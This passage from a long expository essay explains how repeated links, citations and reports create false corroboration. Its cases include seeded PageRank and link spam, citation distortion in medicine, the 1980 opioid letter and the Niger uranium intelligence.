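PathRank achieves this by ignoring how many pages support a claim. Five newspapers reprinting one agency story would rightly count no more than the agency, but five that had each tested the water themselves would count no more than the one closest to the checked sources. Liu and colleagues cite Tang and others, who found that scores based on shortest paths and maximum flow are less informative to users than PageRank when nobody is cheating.

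Relying on a single trusted page also skews the ranking, because the surfer keeps returning to that page, which gives it at least 15% of the total score. Farach-Colton and colleagues suggest running the calculation from several trusted pages, giving each page the lowest of its scores, and then rescaling these lowest scores to add up to one. A page that scores well only because it is close to one of the trusted pages loses that advantage. To the best of their knowledge, Google used this version to rank search results and never used ordinary PageRank.

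They proved that the method gives nearly undistorted scores and still resists spam, but their proof requires a surfer who jumps less than once in 6,000 clicks on a web of a billion pages. Such a surfer would spend far longer inside a spammer's pages, so the guarantee against spam is much weaker than it would be with a jump every seven clicks or so.

### Getting trust without earning it

Seeded trust reaches a spam page only through trusted pages, so spammers try to get links from them. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe two easy methods. A spammer can post links on an unmoderated message board. A spammer can also set up a "honey pot", a site that offers something useful, such as copies of technical manuals, but contains hidden links to spam. People link to the manuals in good faith, and trust passes from their pages through the hidden links to the spam.

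Buying a link works the same way, but controlling a whole site can pass on much more trust. If a trusted site has 50 outgoing links, someone who controls it can point them all at one page and send that page 50 times as much trust as a single bought link would.

If a site's owner lets its domain name expire, a spammer can register it, and existing links to the old site will then lead to the spammer's. The people who made those links endorsed the old site, but a link doesn't record what was on the page when the link was made. Wu and colleagues warn that a spammer may take over an expired name that is in the seed set.

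Each of the 178 seeds in the AltaVista test received at least 0.15/178 of all trust, about 26,000 times the average site's share. A spammer who took over one seed and linked it only to their own pages would hold at least 1/178, or 0.56%, of all the trust on the web. In a larger seed set, each seed receives less trust, but the set is harder to check. Wu and colleagues considered it impractical to check their 20,005 Swiss seeds by hand, and 95 of them were on the list of known spam. If those 95 had passed trust only among themselves, they would have held about 0.47% of it, nearly as much as a spammer could hold by taking over one of the 178 AltaVista seeds.

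A trusted site's owner can also rent out space on it. Suppose the newspaper in the reservoir town lets a company that sells water filters publish a page under the newspaper's web address. The page may then rank well because of the newspaper's reputation, although no reporter or editor worked on it. Gyöngyi and colleagues ran into a version of this problem in their test. They discarded 22 sites that hosted many people's personal pages, because they could not label a whole site good or bad when so many people wrote for it. They noted that judging individual pages would avoid this problem but require many more checks.

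Google calls this practice "site reputation abuse". It introduced a policy against it in March 2024 and updated the policy that November, according to Search Engine Land's *EU investigating Google over site reputation abuse policy*. Google argues that without the policy, other companies' material would rank higher than it deserves, according to EMARKETER's *EU investigates whether Google Search rules threaten visibility of brand-sponsored content*.

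Publishers complained that the policy reduced their income. On 13 November 2025 the European Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on how the largest online platforms treat other businesses (eucrim, *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*). The Commission was concerned that Google was demoting news sites for carrying content from commercial partners, which the Commission considered a "common and legitimate way" for publishers to earn money. Google called the inquiry "misguided" and "without merit", The Current reported. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaching the law.

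Both positions are reasonable up to a point. A newspaper needs money, and a page does not become false because a partner paid for it. But the people who linked to the newspaper were endorsing its reporting, so a search engine that lets the filter company's page benefit from those links is counting endorsements that nobody gave that page. The case is harder when the newspaper's own editors chose and checked the partner's material, because the newspaper then has some claim to be vouching for it. A search engine would have to find out how much checking the editors did, which the links do not show.

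In August 2026, Google made a concession in Europe to try to settle the case, which was still open. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, reported that from 30 August Google would stop applying manual demotions, the penalties its staff impose, to results that users see in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. The penalties remain elsewhere, so the same page can appear in results in Berlin but not in Boston, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*.

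## How citation and quotation chains turn a claim into an accepted fact

A citation in a scientific paper is more precise than a link to a newspaper, which doesn't show which stories the linker vouches for. The citation usually follows a particular sentence and names the work that is supposed to support it, so a reader can check whether it does. Few readers have the time, and a claim can collect hundreds of citations before anyone compares it with the evidence.

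Citation laundering can begin with a single reference. Suppose a doctor writes in a journal that lead from the town's reservoir has made children ill, and cites the laboratory's report on the water. The laboratory examined no children, so its report does not support the claim, but later writers will see a claim that seems to have laboratory evidence. The claim gains this unearned standing whether the doctor lied or was just in a hurry.

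An honest miscitation is an innocent mistake about what a source contains, and many give the claim no unearned authority. If a doctor copies a test reading of 18 as 19, the claim's standing hardly changes. A second-hand citation names a work that the writer knows only from someone else's account. A doctor might read about a laboratory test in a newspaper and cite the laboratory. The citation could still be accurate, but it will be wrong if the newspaper's account is wrong. Writers long credited William Stewart, a US Surgeon General, with declaring infectious disease a dying field. According to *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart*, he never promoted that idea. Speakers misremembered a speech more than two decades old, no one could produce the transcript, and someone published the story with an incorrect citation.

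Members of a citation cartel cite one another to raise their citation counts. Their references may all be accurate, and the practice inflates the standing of people and papers more than that of any claim. *Detecting anomalous referencing patterns in PubMed papers* describes a method for finding researchers who receive unusually many citations from single papers. This may expose cartels, as well as peer reviewers who use their position to collect citations. The method would not flag the doctor's one reference to the laboratory.

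### A claim about muscle disease

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Steven Greenberg (2009) traced one claim about sporadic inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease, through an entire medical literature. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres. Many specialists believed this, and at least 200 journal articles had stated it.

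Greenberg searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and found 766 papers in English that might discuss the subject. Of these, 242 contained statements about beta amyloid, or the molecules it comes from, in this disease. He copied out each statement with its references, which gave him 675 citations. He classified each paper as a report of data on patients' muscle, a review, a study of cells or animals, or something else, and each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. A colleague checked the extraction for 17% of the papers, including every paper with data.

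He then ran Kleinberg's method for finding authorities among web pages on this network of papers. The top ten authorities all supported the claim. Only four contained data on patients' muscle. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data.

Greenberg calls the first distortion citation bias, the systematic ignoring of papers that conflict with a claim. Six papers had data that weakened or refuted the beta amyloid claim. Three independent laboratories had examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands. The four supportive papers nevertheless received 94% of the 214 citations to data on the question. The laboratory behind those four papers had also written two of the six neglected ones, so hostility to rival laboratories does not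 explain the bias. In one of the two, it reported that invading immune cells produced beta amyloid in all the inflammatory muscle diseases. It never cited this result again, though it made 104 citations to other data papers on beta amyloid.

Amplification is the growth of support for a claim through citations to papers that have no data on it. In the citation network Greenberg studied, most of it came through review articles. He counted citation paths, the routes a reader could follow from one paper to the next, and found that 95% of them ran through four reviews by a single research group. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, and supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. By the end of that period, the critical view had 21 citations and 28 paths.

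Counting citation paths exaggerates repetition. Ten papers that each cite all the earlier ones contain 45 citations but 1,013 paths, and an eleventh would add ten citations and 1,023 paths, even if it had no new data. The 220,553 paths therefore measure how thoroughly the papers cited one another. The original evidence supporting the claim came from one laboratory's experiments.

Invention, Greenberg's third distortion, creates a "fact" that no experiment established. The laboratory had proposed that beta amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited this proposal but stated without qualification that the deposits come before other damage. Twenty-seven papers made some version of this claim, and nine of their 37 supporting citations led to papers that contained no statement about timing. Some authors also cited conference abstracts as full papers, which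 made unreviewed results look peer-reviewed.

Greenberg's category of invention also includes citing a paper for the opposite of what it found. One group had found no beta amyloid, or the protein it comes from, in three of five patients, and found it in only a few fibres of the other two. Three papers cited this group as confirming the claim. Over the next ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

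These distortions also appeared in funded grant proposals. Greenberg requested 27 proposals from the US National Institutes of Health under the Freedom of Information Act and received nine, all of them funded. Eight contained citation bias or invention. Of their 23 citations to data on the claim, 20 were to the supportive papers, one was to critical work, and two misreported the cited data. One proposal justified its focus on beta amyloid by stating that the protein accumulates early, and cited two papers. The first had offered this as a hypothesis, and the second had called it likely, citing the first.

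Greenberg tested how citing the ignored papers would have changed the network, though not whether the claim was true. Wherever a paper made the claim, he added citations to the contrary findings available at the time, and five of the six ignored papers became authorities too. He concludes that without citation bias, belief would have been balanced between the two sides. That goes a little too far, because an authority score is based on citations, not on the strength of the data. Contrary results from several laboratories might deserve more weight than supportive results from one.

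He offers two explanations that do not require dishonesty. Scientists who fail to find something have little more to write about it, so they seldom cite the result again, while a positive finding leads to more papers. The field may also have been in an information cascade, in which people follow the prevailing view instead of their own information because they expect to gain by it. Funding agencies, for example, want strong hypotheses based on the current literature, and researchers can supply one by repeating a popular claim.

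A similar pattern appears in research on removing bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. In a citation network built from 51 follow-up studies, a paper questioning whether the surgery works received only two citations, according to *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*. But a concentrated network does not always keep newcomers from being cited. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* reports that five of the six most cited authors in research on chlorinated pools and childhood asthma worked in one group, yet 11 of the 12 papers that could have cited a 2011 study by less-cited authors did so.

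In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) used Greenberg's approach to trace two familiar figures through 3,693 documents: that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and that it takes 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for these figures contained original data. For the crop figure, 40% of citation paths ended at documents that did not contain it, and another 40% ended at documents that stated it without data or a source.

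Puy and colleagues also found that about 9% of citation paths turned a hedged figure into an exact one, while about 8% did the reverse. That looks more like careless copying than a steady push towards certainty. When they recalculated the figures from the available data, 95% of their simulations put irrigation's share of water withdrawals between 70% and 85%, and its share of wheat and maize between 23% and 44%. So the figure for water was badly sourced but not far wrong, and the 40% for crops was near the top of its range.

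### Estimating who read the paper

Greenberg and Puy's group had to read thousands of statements. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, found an easier way to detect copying. Of about 4,300 citations to a famous 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, 196 had a misprint in the volume, page or year, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one appeared 78 times. Many people are unlikely to mistype a page number in the same way by chance, so most of those who repeated a misprint must have copied the reference from someone else's list.

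At least 151 of the 196 misprinted citations (196 minus the 45 distinct misprints) repeated an earlier misprint. If the other 45 all came from people who consulted the original paper, the share who did so is 23% (45/196). But some of those 45 people probably made their mistake while copying, so the estimate needs another argument. Their later *Theory of citing* (2011) gives one, which assumes that people are equally likely to introduce a misprint whether or not they have seen the original. Each misprint was copied about 3.4 times on average (151/45), so each citation taken from the original was probably copied about 3.4 times too. One citation in every 4.4 would then come from the original, which is again 23%. A fuller model that allows for the time misprints need to spread gives 17%.

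In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, Simkin and Roychowdhury extended the work to twelve famous papers. Their estimates of the share of citers who had read the original ranged from 10% to 49%, depending on the paper. Assuming the same rate for all twelve, they put the share at about 18%, with a 95% chance that it is below 34%. They concluded that people copied 70% to 90% of scientific citations from other reference lists.

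Critics raised several objections:

- **Copying a reference is not the same as failing to read the paper.** Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that someone with the paper at hand has little reason to copy its details from an unreliable list. They call anyone who consulted the paper or a trusted database a "reader", which is generous.
- **Authors may repeat their own misprints.** Allowing for this raises the simple estimate for the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper from 23% to 29%.
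- **Some slips are easier to make than others.** But even a slip that accounted for one misprint in fifty should have turned up about four times among the 196, and not 78.
- **The citation database may have introduced some of the errors.** It had done so in 16 of the 88 cases they checked against the printed articles.

The most serious objection is that people may copy a reference to a paper they have read. A physicist who studied the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper years ago might well copy its page number from a colleague. Physicists can also learn a famous result correctly from a textbook, so copying the reference does not mean misunderstanding the work. The misprints are good evidence that copying is common, but much weaker evidence that people haven't read the paper. The estimate also depends on how famous the paper is, because people are more likely to come across an obscure paper directly.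 For a paper with ten citations, the model implies that about four of the ten citers consulted it.

An earlier case is more worrying because people copied a misquotation. Jonathan and Stephen Cole quoted a passage by the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset with three distortions. Hoerman and Nowicke, whose study Simkin and Roychowdhury describe, found seven papers that cited the Coles and also quoted the passage. Six had all three distortions, and the passage's original meaning had changed.

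### How often papers misstate their sources

Researchers have measured misquotation by comparing medical papers with the works they cite. In these studies, a quotation is any claim that a paper credits to a source, with or without quotation marks. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations contained an error, and 11.9% a major one. Mogull's *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (2017) put the total error rate at 14.5%. Most of the difference arose because earlier reviews had divided the number of errors by the number of works cited. Papers often cite the same work more than once, so this inflated the rate.

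Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, updated their review to 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations.

| Kind of error | Share of quotations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 16.9% | 14.1% to 20.0% |
| Major (the source does not support the claim) | 8.0% | 6.4% to 10.0% |
| Minor | 7.8% | 5.7% to 10.5% |
| Second-hand (the cited work was itself citing another) | 5.3% | 3.3% to 8.5% |

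The drop from 25.4% to 16.9% came from the change in denominator, not from better scholarship. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the 28 older studies with the new denominator, they got 17.0%. They found no trend in errors over about forty years, and papers in prestigious journals were only slightly more accurate. Results vary so much that the rate in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere between 5% and 46%. Outside medicine, a study of 306 citations in ecology, which *MyCites* describes, found that 7.2% had no support in the cited article, close to the medical figure for major errors.

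A typical major error is to cite a source on a condition that the source never mentions. A typical minor one is to write "42 patients" for a study of 42 abscesses in 40 patients. If a claim passed through five citations, each with an independent 8% chance of a major error, the chance of no major error would be about two-thirds. Laplace did the same calculation for a chain of witnesses, whom he assumed to be less reliable.

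Most errors probably do not travel that far. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* (Liu, Xu and Huang, 2026) mentions a study of frequently cited biomedical papers in which about a fifth of the inaccurate citations belonged to existing chains of inaccurate ones, and the rest were new mistakes. Liu, Xu and Huang themselves studied hidden second-hand citation, where a writer takes a point from one paper and cites only the older paper behind it. They flagged pairs of papers that described a source in similar words and shared at least ten references. Three experts confirmed 85 of the 100 flagged cases they reviewed. Nearly all of the flagged citations came from introductions and discussions, where authors explain why their subject matters. Puy's group also found the irrigation figures mostly in the opening lines of papers.

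### The 1980 letter on opioid addiction

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University Medical Center. Porter and Jick had checked their files on 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, about one in 3,000 of those treated. They concluded that addiction was rare in medical patients with no such history, despite the wide use of narcotics in hospitals. The letter did not report doses, lengths of treatment or what happened after patients went home.

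*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) found 608 articles that had cited Porter and Jick's letter by March 2017. Of these, 439 (72.2%) used it to support the claim that patients who take opioids seldom become addicted, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that Porter and Jick's patients were in hospital. Eleven other letters published in the same journal at about the same time had a median of 11 citations.

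Retellings mostly kept the figure of four cases but applied it to people taking opioids at home for months for a bad back, instead of people recovering in hospital. Some writers went further, and one wrote that patients in pain with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction", as CBS News reported. Jick told the Associated Press that the letter had no bearing on long-term use outside hospital.

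Citations of Porter and Jick's letter rose sharply after Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin, a long-acting opioid, in 1995. By 1997 Purdue's promotional material for doctors claimed an addiction risk of less than 1%, according to ProMarket. *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective* traces that figure to the letter and to a study of 10,000 burn patients. The figure was true of Porter and Jick's patients, so a doctor who looked up the letter would have found support for it and would have had to notice that those patients were different from their own.

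Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024), in *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, searched documents that opioid companies had released through lawsuits. They found 3,666 that mentioned the letter or one of 14 other papers. Purdue gave its sales staff a template for answering doctors who worried about addiction. The template cited the letter but misstated how long the patients had taken opioids. An application to the US drug regulator listed the letter among its references without discussing it. The 15 papers also appeared in training courses and textbooks, and non-industry organizations began to repeat the same claims.

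The idea of "pseudoaddiction", that a patient who seems addicted may just need more pain relief, came from a 1989 report on a single patient. *Pseudoaddiction* (Greene and Chambers, 2015) found 224 articles that discussed it by 2014. Only 18 of them contributed to the idea or questioned it, and none tested it empirically. A network of clinicians who treat homeless people nevertheless advised ruling out pseudoaddiction before diagnosing a substance use disorder.

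In BuzzFeed News' *How 2 Science Papers From The ‘80s Helped Spark The Opioid Crisis*, the pain specialist Mark Sullivan said the letter's influence lasted partly because the journal was prestigious and few doctors could easily check the letter. Before journals went online, a doctor would have had to find the printed issue in a medical library.

Leung and colleagues believe that these citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing prescribers' fears. That is plausible, but counting citations cannot show how large the contribution was. Citations rose after the marketing began, so companies may have created much of the letter's fame, and they could have used other papers without it. The 439 supportive citations added no patients to the original 11,882.

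### When the correction is wrong too

People correcting the record also misquote the letter. The CBS News story says that doctors gave the drugs to nearly 40,000 patients, but that is the number monitored. Rutgers' *The Four-Sentence Letter Behind the Rise of Oxycontin* reports two cases of addiction instead of four, and its title miscounts the letter's five sentences. *The opioid epidemic*, a paper critical of the letter's influence, says the four patients were addicted "after leaving the hospital", a period the letter does not cover. These errors don't make the old claim true, but anyone who cites the corrections without finding the letter will pass them on.

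The story of spinach is a purer case, because the correction itself had no source. Many people believe that spinach is unusually rich in iron. A common correction is that scientists in the 1890s misplaced a decimal point and reported ten times too much. The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), a blog on academic publishing, describes how Ole Bjørn Rekdal investigated this explanation in *Academic Urban Legends* and found it as poorly supported as the myth it was meant to correct. Rekdal found that a writer named Hamblin had told the decimal-point story without documentation, and that numerous authors had then spread it through journals and books.

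The criminologist Mike Sutton suggested other causes, including contaminated samples and confusion between fresh and dried spinach. A 1908 table in *Dietetic Notes* lists 40 milligrams of iron per 100 grams of spinach, with a warning that its figures are for dried food. Fresh spinach is about nine-tenths water, so 100 grams of it would contain only about 4 milligrams. A reader who missed the warning would overstate the iron in fresh spinach tenfold without any misplaced decimal point. The table is evidence that such a mistake was possible, but it does not prove that the myth began this way.

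The decimal-point story had an advantage over the original myth because people who repeated it could feel they were being careful. For this reason, people probably check debunkings less than they should.

### How long correction takes

Most citation is routine and reliable. An estimated 17% of medical quotations contain an error, and roughly half of those errors are minor. Scientists have to rely on one another's summaries, for the reasons Hardwig gave. Baethge and Jergas add that errors often have innocent causes, such as misreading a source or revising a manuscript without updating its references. A wrong citation does not make a claim false, and they found little firm evidence of how much harm such errors do. However, an earlier study by Baethge judged only 5% of misquotations negligible for the message of the paper that contained them, so an error classed as minor may still matter.

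Fields do correct themselves, but it can take decades. Leung and colleagues found that authors had become much less likely to cite the 1980 letter approvingly in the years before 2017, when the journal added a warning to it. By then the letter was 37 years old, and more than 183,000 people in the United States had died from prescription opioids between 1999 and 2015. In the muscle-disease literature, authors were still mostly ignoring the contrary data 12 years after its publication. Pseudoaddiction went 25 years without an empirical test, and writers have repeated the irrigation figures for about 50 years.

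These cases cannot give a typical time, because researchers investigated them after noticing that something had gone wrong. Mistakes fixed in the next paper rarely become case studies. Studies of retracted papers have less of this problem, since journals retract papers for many reasons and mark the retraction publicly. *Inaccuracy in the Scientific Record and Open Postpublication Critique* reports that several such studies, in biomedicine and psychology, found that researchers kept citing papers approvingly after retraction. People who look up a paper can see the retraction notice, but those who copy the reference from another list may never see it.

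## Circular reporting in intelligence, news and Wikipedia

A scientific paper lists its references, so a patient reader like Greenberg can trace a claim back to its data. Reporters and intelligence officers often withhold their sources' names, sometimes to protect lives, so readers are unlikely to notice when several reports come from the same source.

Circular reporting, in which one source passes for several, can even lead people to mistake their own story, repeated back to them, for independent confirmation. This seems to have happened to Alex Haley while he was researching *Roots*, his 1976 novel about his family's history. He told a group of Gambian experts the story he had grown up with, about an ancestor named Kunta Kinte who was kidnapped while gathering wood. The experts looked for an oral historian who knew the story, and a man in the town of Juffure told Haley a strikingly similar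 one. Researchers later concluded that the man was repeating what Haley had told the experts.

A loop like that can form without anyone lying, but people can also create one deliberately. In 2003 Scott Ritter, a former UN weapons inspector, accused the British intelligence service MI6 of feeding the press dubious single-source stories about Iraq, which governments then used to support their own claims. MI6's papers confirmed only that in 1998 it had planned to publicize the discovery of traces of nerve agent on Iraqi warheads, and that it dropped the plan when someone leaked the finding first.

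Honest and contrived repetition can produce the same pattern of reports, so an investigator who wants to show that someone contrived it needs evidence about the originator, such as signs that they placed a story, hid their part in it and then cited it. People who build networks of websites to influence chatbots are also contriving repetition. Asking the originator where a story came from will usually help a reader if the originator was only careless, but a dishonest one will have prepared an answer.

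### The Niger uranium claim

In January 2003 President George W. Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Saddam Hussein had "recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa". The United States invaded Iraq two months later. Searchers found no revived nuclear programme, and the best-known evidence for the uranium claim turned out to be forged documents.

On 15 October 2001, a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger planned to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. News reports widely identify the service as Italian, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. The CIA summarized the report for senior officials and noted that no other source corroborated it. The service sent a more detailed report in February 2002, including what it said was the text of an agreement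 for 500 tons a year, and another report in March. The CIA did not know how the service had obtained any of this information.

The extra detail impressed analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Analysts at the State Department's intelligence bureau remained sceptical because a French-led consortium controlled Niger's mines and would have had little reason to supply Iraq.

As officials summarized the claim for one another, they dropped the caveats. The DIA wrote it up in February without judging its credibility. In July the Department of Energy listed the deal as one of three signs that Iraq might be restarting its nuclear programme. In September the DIA wrote that Iraq had been "vigorously trying to procure" uranium. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint assessment by the US agencies, drew largely on that DIA paper and one by the CIA, and repeated the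 phrase. The Senate intelligence committee's *Niger Conclusions* found in 2004 that the phrase overstated what the agencies knew. State Department analysts had written a dissent calling the claim "highly dubious", but staff accidentally placed it about 60 pages from the passage on uranium.

In February 2002 the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador who had once served in Niger, to make inquiries there. Former officials told him they knew of no sale. One former prime minister recalled meeting an Iraqi delegation in 1999 about "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium, but he let the matter drop. Most analysts thought this made the original reports more credible, but the State Department's analysts thought it supported their doubts. Wilson's information was independent of the reports, but it was weak evidence of a deal because it concerned what one man thought some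 visitors wanted.

In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome copies of documents about the supposed uranium sale. The journalist's source had asked for 15,000 euros for them. A State Department analyst noticed that the uranium papers had the same odd stamp as a companion document describing a joint military campaign by Iraq, Iran and others against the major powers. In January 2003 the analyst warned colleagues that the uranium agreement was probably a hoax.

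The CIA already had a copy of the documents, filed in a vault. Its analysts had not looked for one because they believed the foreign service had already sent them the text. They were right that the documents would add nothing to the service's reports. But because the reports repeated the documents, any sign of forgery would have discredited both, so reading the documents was an easy way to test the whole claim.

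A report from the foreign service and one of the documents both gave 7 July 2000 as a Wednesday, but it was a Friday. A shared error of this kind is good evidence of a common source, like the repeated misprints that Simkin and Roychowdhury counted in physics references.

In November 2002 a French official told the State Department that France believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The following March, US officials learned that France had based this view on the same documents. By then the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, had examined them and found forged signatures, faulty letterheads and incorrect official titles. In April the CIA withdrew all three of the foreign intelligence service's reports.

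| What reached Washington | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Three reports from a foreign service, 2001 to 2002 | The forged documents, as the CIA later concluded |
| Papers from an Italian journalist, October 2002 | The forged documents |
| France's assessment, November 2002 | The forged documents |
| Wilson's trip, early 2002 | Separate interviews, which described one ambiguous meeting and no sale |
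| A US Navy report of uranium in a warehouse in Benin, November 2002 | Unclear. It named a businessman whom nobody telephoned, and officials who visited the warehouse saw bales of cotton |

The Los Angeles Times' *Niger Uranium Rumors Wouldn't Die* quotes a US intelligence official as saying that people hadn't realized it was "the same bad information coming in different doors". Reports were still being counted as separate evidence after the documents were exposed as forgeries. In March 2003 the DIA told the defence secretary that the IAEA was dismissing the Niger uranium claim largely because of one set of documents, and that other intelligence supported it. That intelligence consisted of Wilson's trip, the warehouse in Benin and a fax, found on a Somali businessman, that did not mention uranium, Iraq or Niger.

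The president credited the British because their dossier was already public, while the American intelligence was secret. In October 2002 the CIA had persuaded the White House to cut a similar sentence from another speech, calling the evidence weak. In January 2003 a CIA official and a White House official discussed which source to cite and chose the dossier, which Britain had published the previous September. Both later told Senate investigators that they had not discussed whether the claim was credible. Citing the British was accurate, but it gave the claim an allied government's backing, even though the CIA's deputy director had told senators that the reports were not very credible.

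### Britain's other evidence

The British government stood by its claim, saying that its evidence was separate from the forgeries. It had not seen the forged documents when it wrote the dossier, and it had claimed only that Iraq had sought uranium, not bought it. The Butler review, a British inquiry into the intelligence, concluded in 2004 that the evidence was credible, according to *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, a section of the later Iraq Inquiry's report. Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999, and several sources told Britain that the officials went to negotiate a uranium purchase, though the sources disagreed about whether a sale followed.

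MI6 told Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee that it had two independent sources. One relied on documents, The Independent reported, and Britain's electronic eavesdropping agency had also picked up some information. MI6 maintained that the IAEA's finding did not affect its other source. The committee questioned MI6 about its reasons and found this judgement reasonable (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2003).

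Outsiders could not check this. According to the Iraq Inquiry, a minister told Parliament that the information came from another government's intelligence service and that Britain could not pass it on without that service's consent. Intelligence agencies call this restriction the third-party rule, and an agency that breaks it may receive less intelligence in future. Britain did not share the evidence with the CIA. In 2004 a minister told Parliament that Britain had also been unable to share all of it with the Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq after the invasion and found no evidence that Iraq had sought African uranium in the 1990s.

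The Washington Times (2003) quoted unnamed US intelligence sources who thought Britain's separate evidence most likely came from French intelligence. If they were right, and if the French had relied on the same documents here too, that evidence would have come from the same original source as everyone else's. Neither point has been publicly established.

The Iraqi envoy who visited Niger in February 1999 told the IAEA that he had gone to invite Niger's president to Iraq, and extracts from his travel report supported his account. The IAEA acknowledged that it could not prove Iraq had never sought uranium. The Butler review thought the British intelligence credible partly because uranium made up almost three-quarters of Niger's exports. That is a fair point, but the same reasoning would make almost any Iraqi delegation to Niger look suspicious. The British claim may be true, but a reader who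 cannot see its origin should not count each repetition of it as a separate source.

### A news article in a surveillance application

In October 2016 the FBI asked the US court that authorizes intelligence surveillance for permission to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The application relied heavily on reports by Christopher Steele, a former MI6 officer. The research firm Fusion GPS had hired him on behalf of a law firm working for the Democrats. Steele's sources alleged that Page had secretly met powerful Russians in Moscow, which Page denied.

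The FBI also cited a Yahoo News article from 23 September that described the same alleged meetings. Steele had briefed the article's reporter. In a footnote, the FBI acknowledged that the article generally matched Steele's research. It told the court that Fusion GPS or the law firm had probably given the information to the press, and that it did not believe Steele had done so directly.

The Justice Department's inspector general reviewed this application and its three renewals in a report published in December 2019. He found that the FBI had based its belief on the premise that Steele had shared his research only with the FBI and Fusion GPS. But according to the FBI's own file, Steele had told the bureau that he also gave information to the State Department. The inspector general counted this as one of seven significant errors or omissions in the original application, and found 17 across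 all four applications. He also concluded that the FBI had been justified in opening its wider investigation, and he found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had influenced that decision.

Republicans on the House intelligence committee accused the FBI of using Steele's own leak to corroborate him. The committee's Democrats replied that the FBI had cited the article to tell the court about Page's denial. The footnote partly supports the Democrats, because a judge who read it closely would have learned that the article probably came from Steele's research. But it would also have given the judge a mistaken idea of how Steele handled his information, which bears on his credibility.

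The FBI already required agents to keep a document supporting each factual statement in an application. For a statement from an informant, however, the document only had to show that the informant had said it. Such a check can catch a misquotation but not circular reporting.

### Sourcing rules and secrecy

Two directives from the US Director of National Intelligence, both revised in 2015, govern how analysts describe their evidence. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires them to explain the quality and credibility of their sources, state their uncertainty, and distinguish reported information from their assumptions and judgments. Directive 206 requires them to cite the reporting they rely on and describe anything that might affect its credibility, such as a source's access, motives or possible bias. It also encourages a source summary statement, which sets out the strengths and weaknesses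 of the evidence as a whole and identifies the most important sources. Readers of such a statement on Niger in 2002 could have learned that the claim of a deal came from three reports by one foreign service whose own source was unknown.

Rules like these are useful against what Senate investigators called "layering", in which analysts build one judgement on another and leave out the uncertainty. The 2002 estimate put Iraq's stock of chemical agent at up to 500 tons. That figure relied largely on a judgement that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons, which relied largely on the presence of a particular tanker truck. Having to cite the underlying evidence for each step would have made it hard for an analyst to hide how little there was.

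But agencies disguise their sources to protect them, which limits how fully analysts can describe them. The CIA's report on Wilson's trip, for example, called him "a contact with excellent access" without mentioning that he was a former ambassador. Two reports credited to "a foreign government service" may come from two services or from one, and the third-party rule can stop the recipients from checking with each other.

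The agencies can also mistake many reports for many sources, even when they know that all the reports come from one person. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. The service would not let US officials question him directly. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the DIA passed on almost 100 reports from him, and US agencies raised their assessment of the threat, citing a "substantial volume" of new information. Investigators found no mobile factories after the invasion.

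There is good reason to keep sources secret, since exposing an informant may get them killed. But secret sources warrant more scepticism about their independence than public ones, because fewer people can notice when they share an origin.

### News agencies, press releases and the two-source rule

Much of the repetition in newspapers is a normal part of the business. A news agency, or wire service, such as Reuters or Britain's Press Association sells stories that subscribers can print whole, shorten or rewrite. Newspapers also sell finished articles to one another, which is called syndication. Companies, charities and government departments write press releases about themselves and give them away, hoping journalists will use them.

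Many newsrooms want a second source before they publish a sensitive claim from an unnamed person, a practice the *Washington Post*'s Watergate reporting made famous in the 1970s. It guards well against one person's lie or mistake, but only if the second person learned of the matter separately. The Yahoo News reporter had Steele's account and quoted a US law enforcement official, who said that Page's contacts with Russians were being looked at. The official could confirm the government's interest in Page, but this was no evidence that the alleged secret meetings had happened, because the reports of them that officials had received were Steele's own. Asking each source "How do you know?" would often expose the problem, though a source may refuse to answer.

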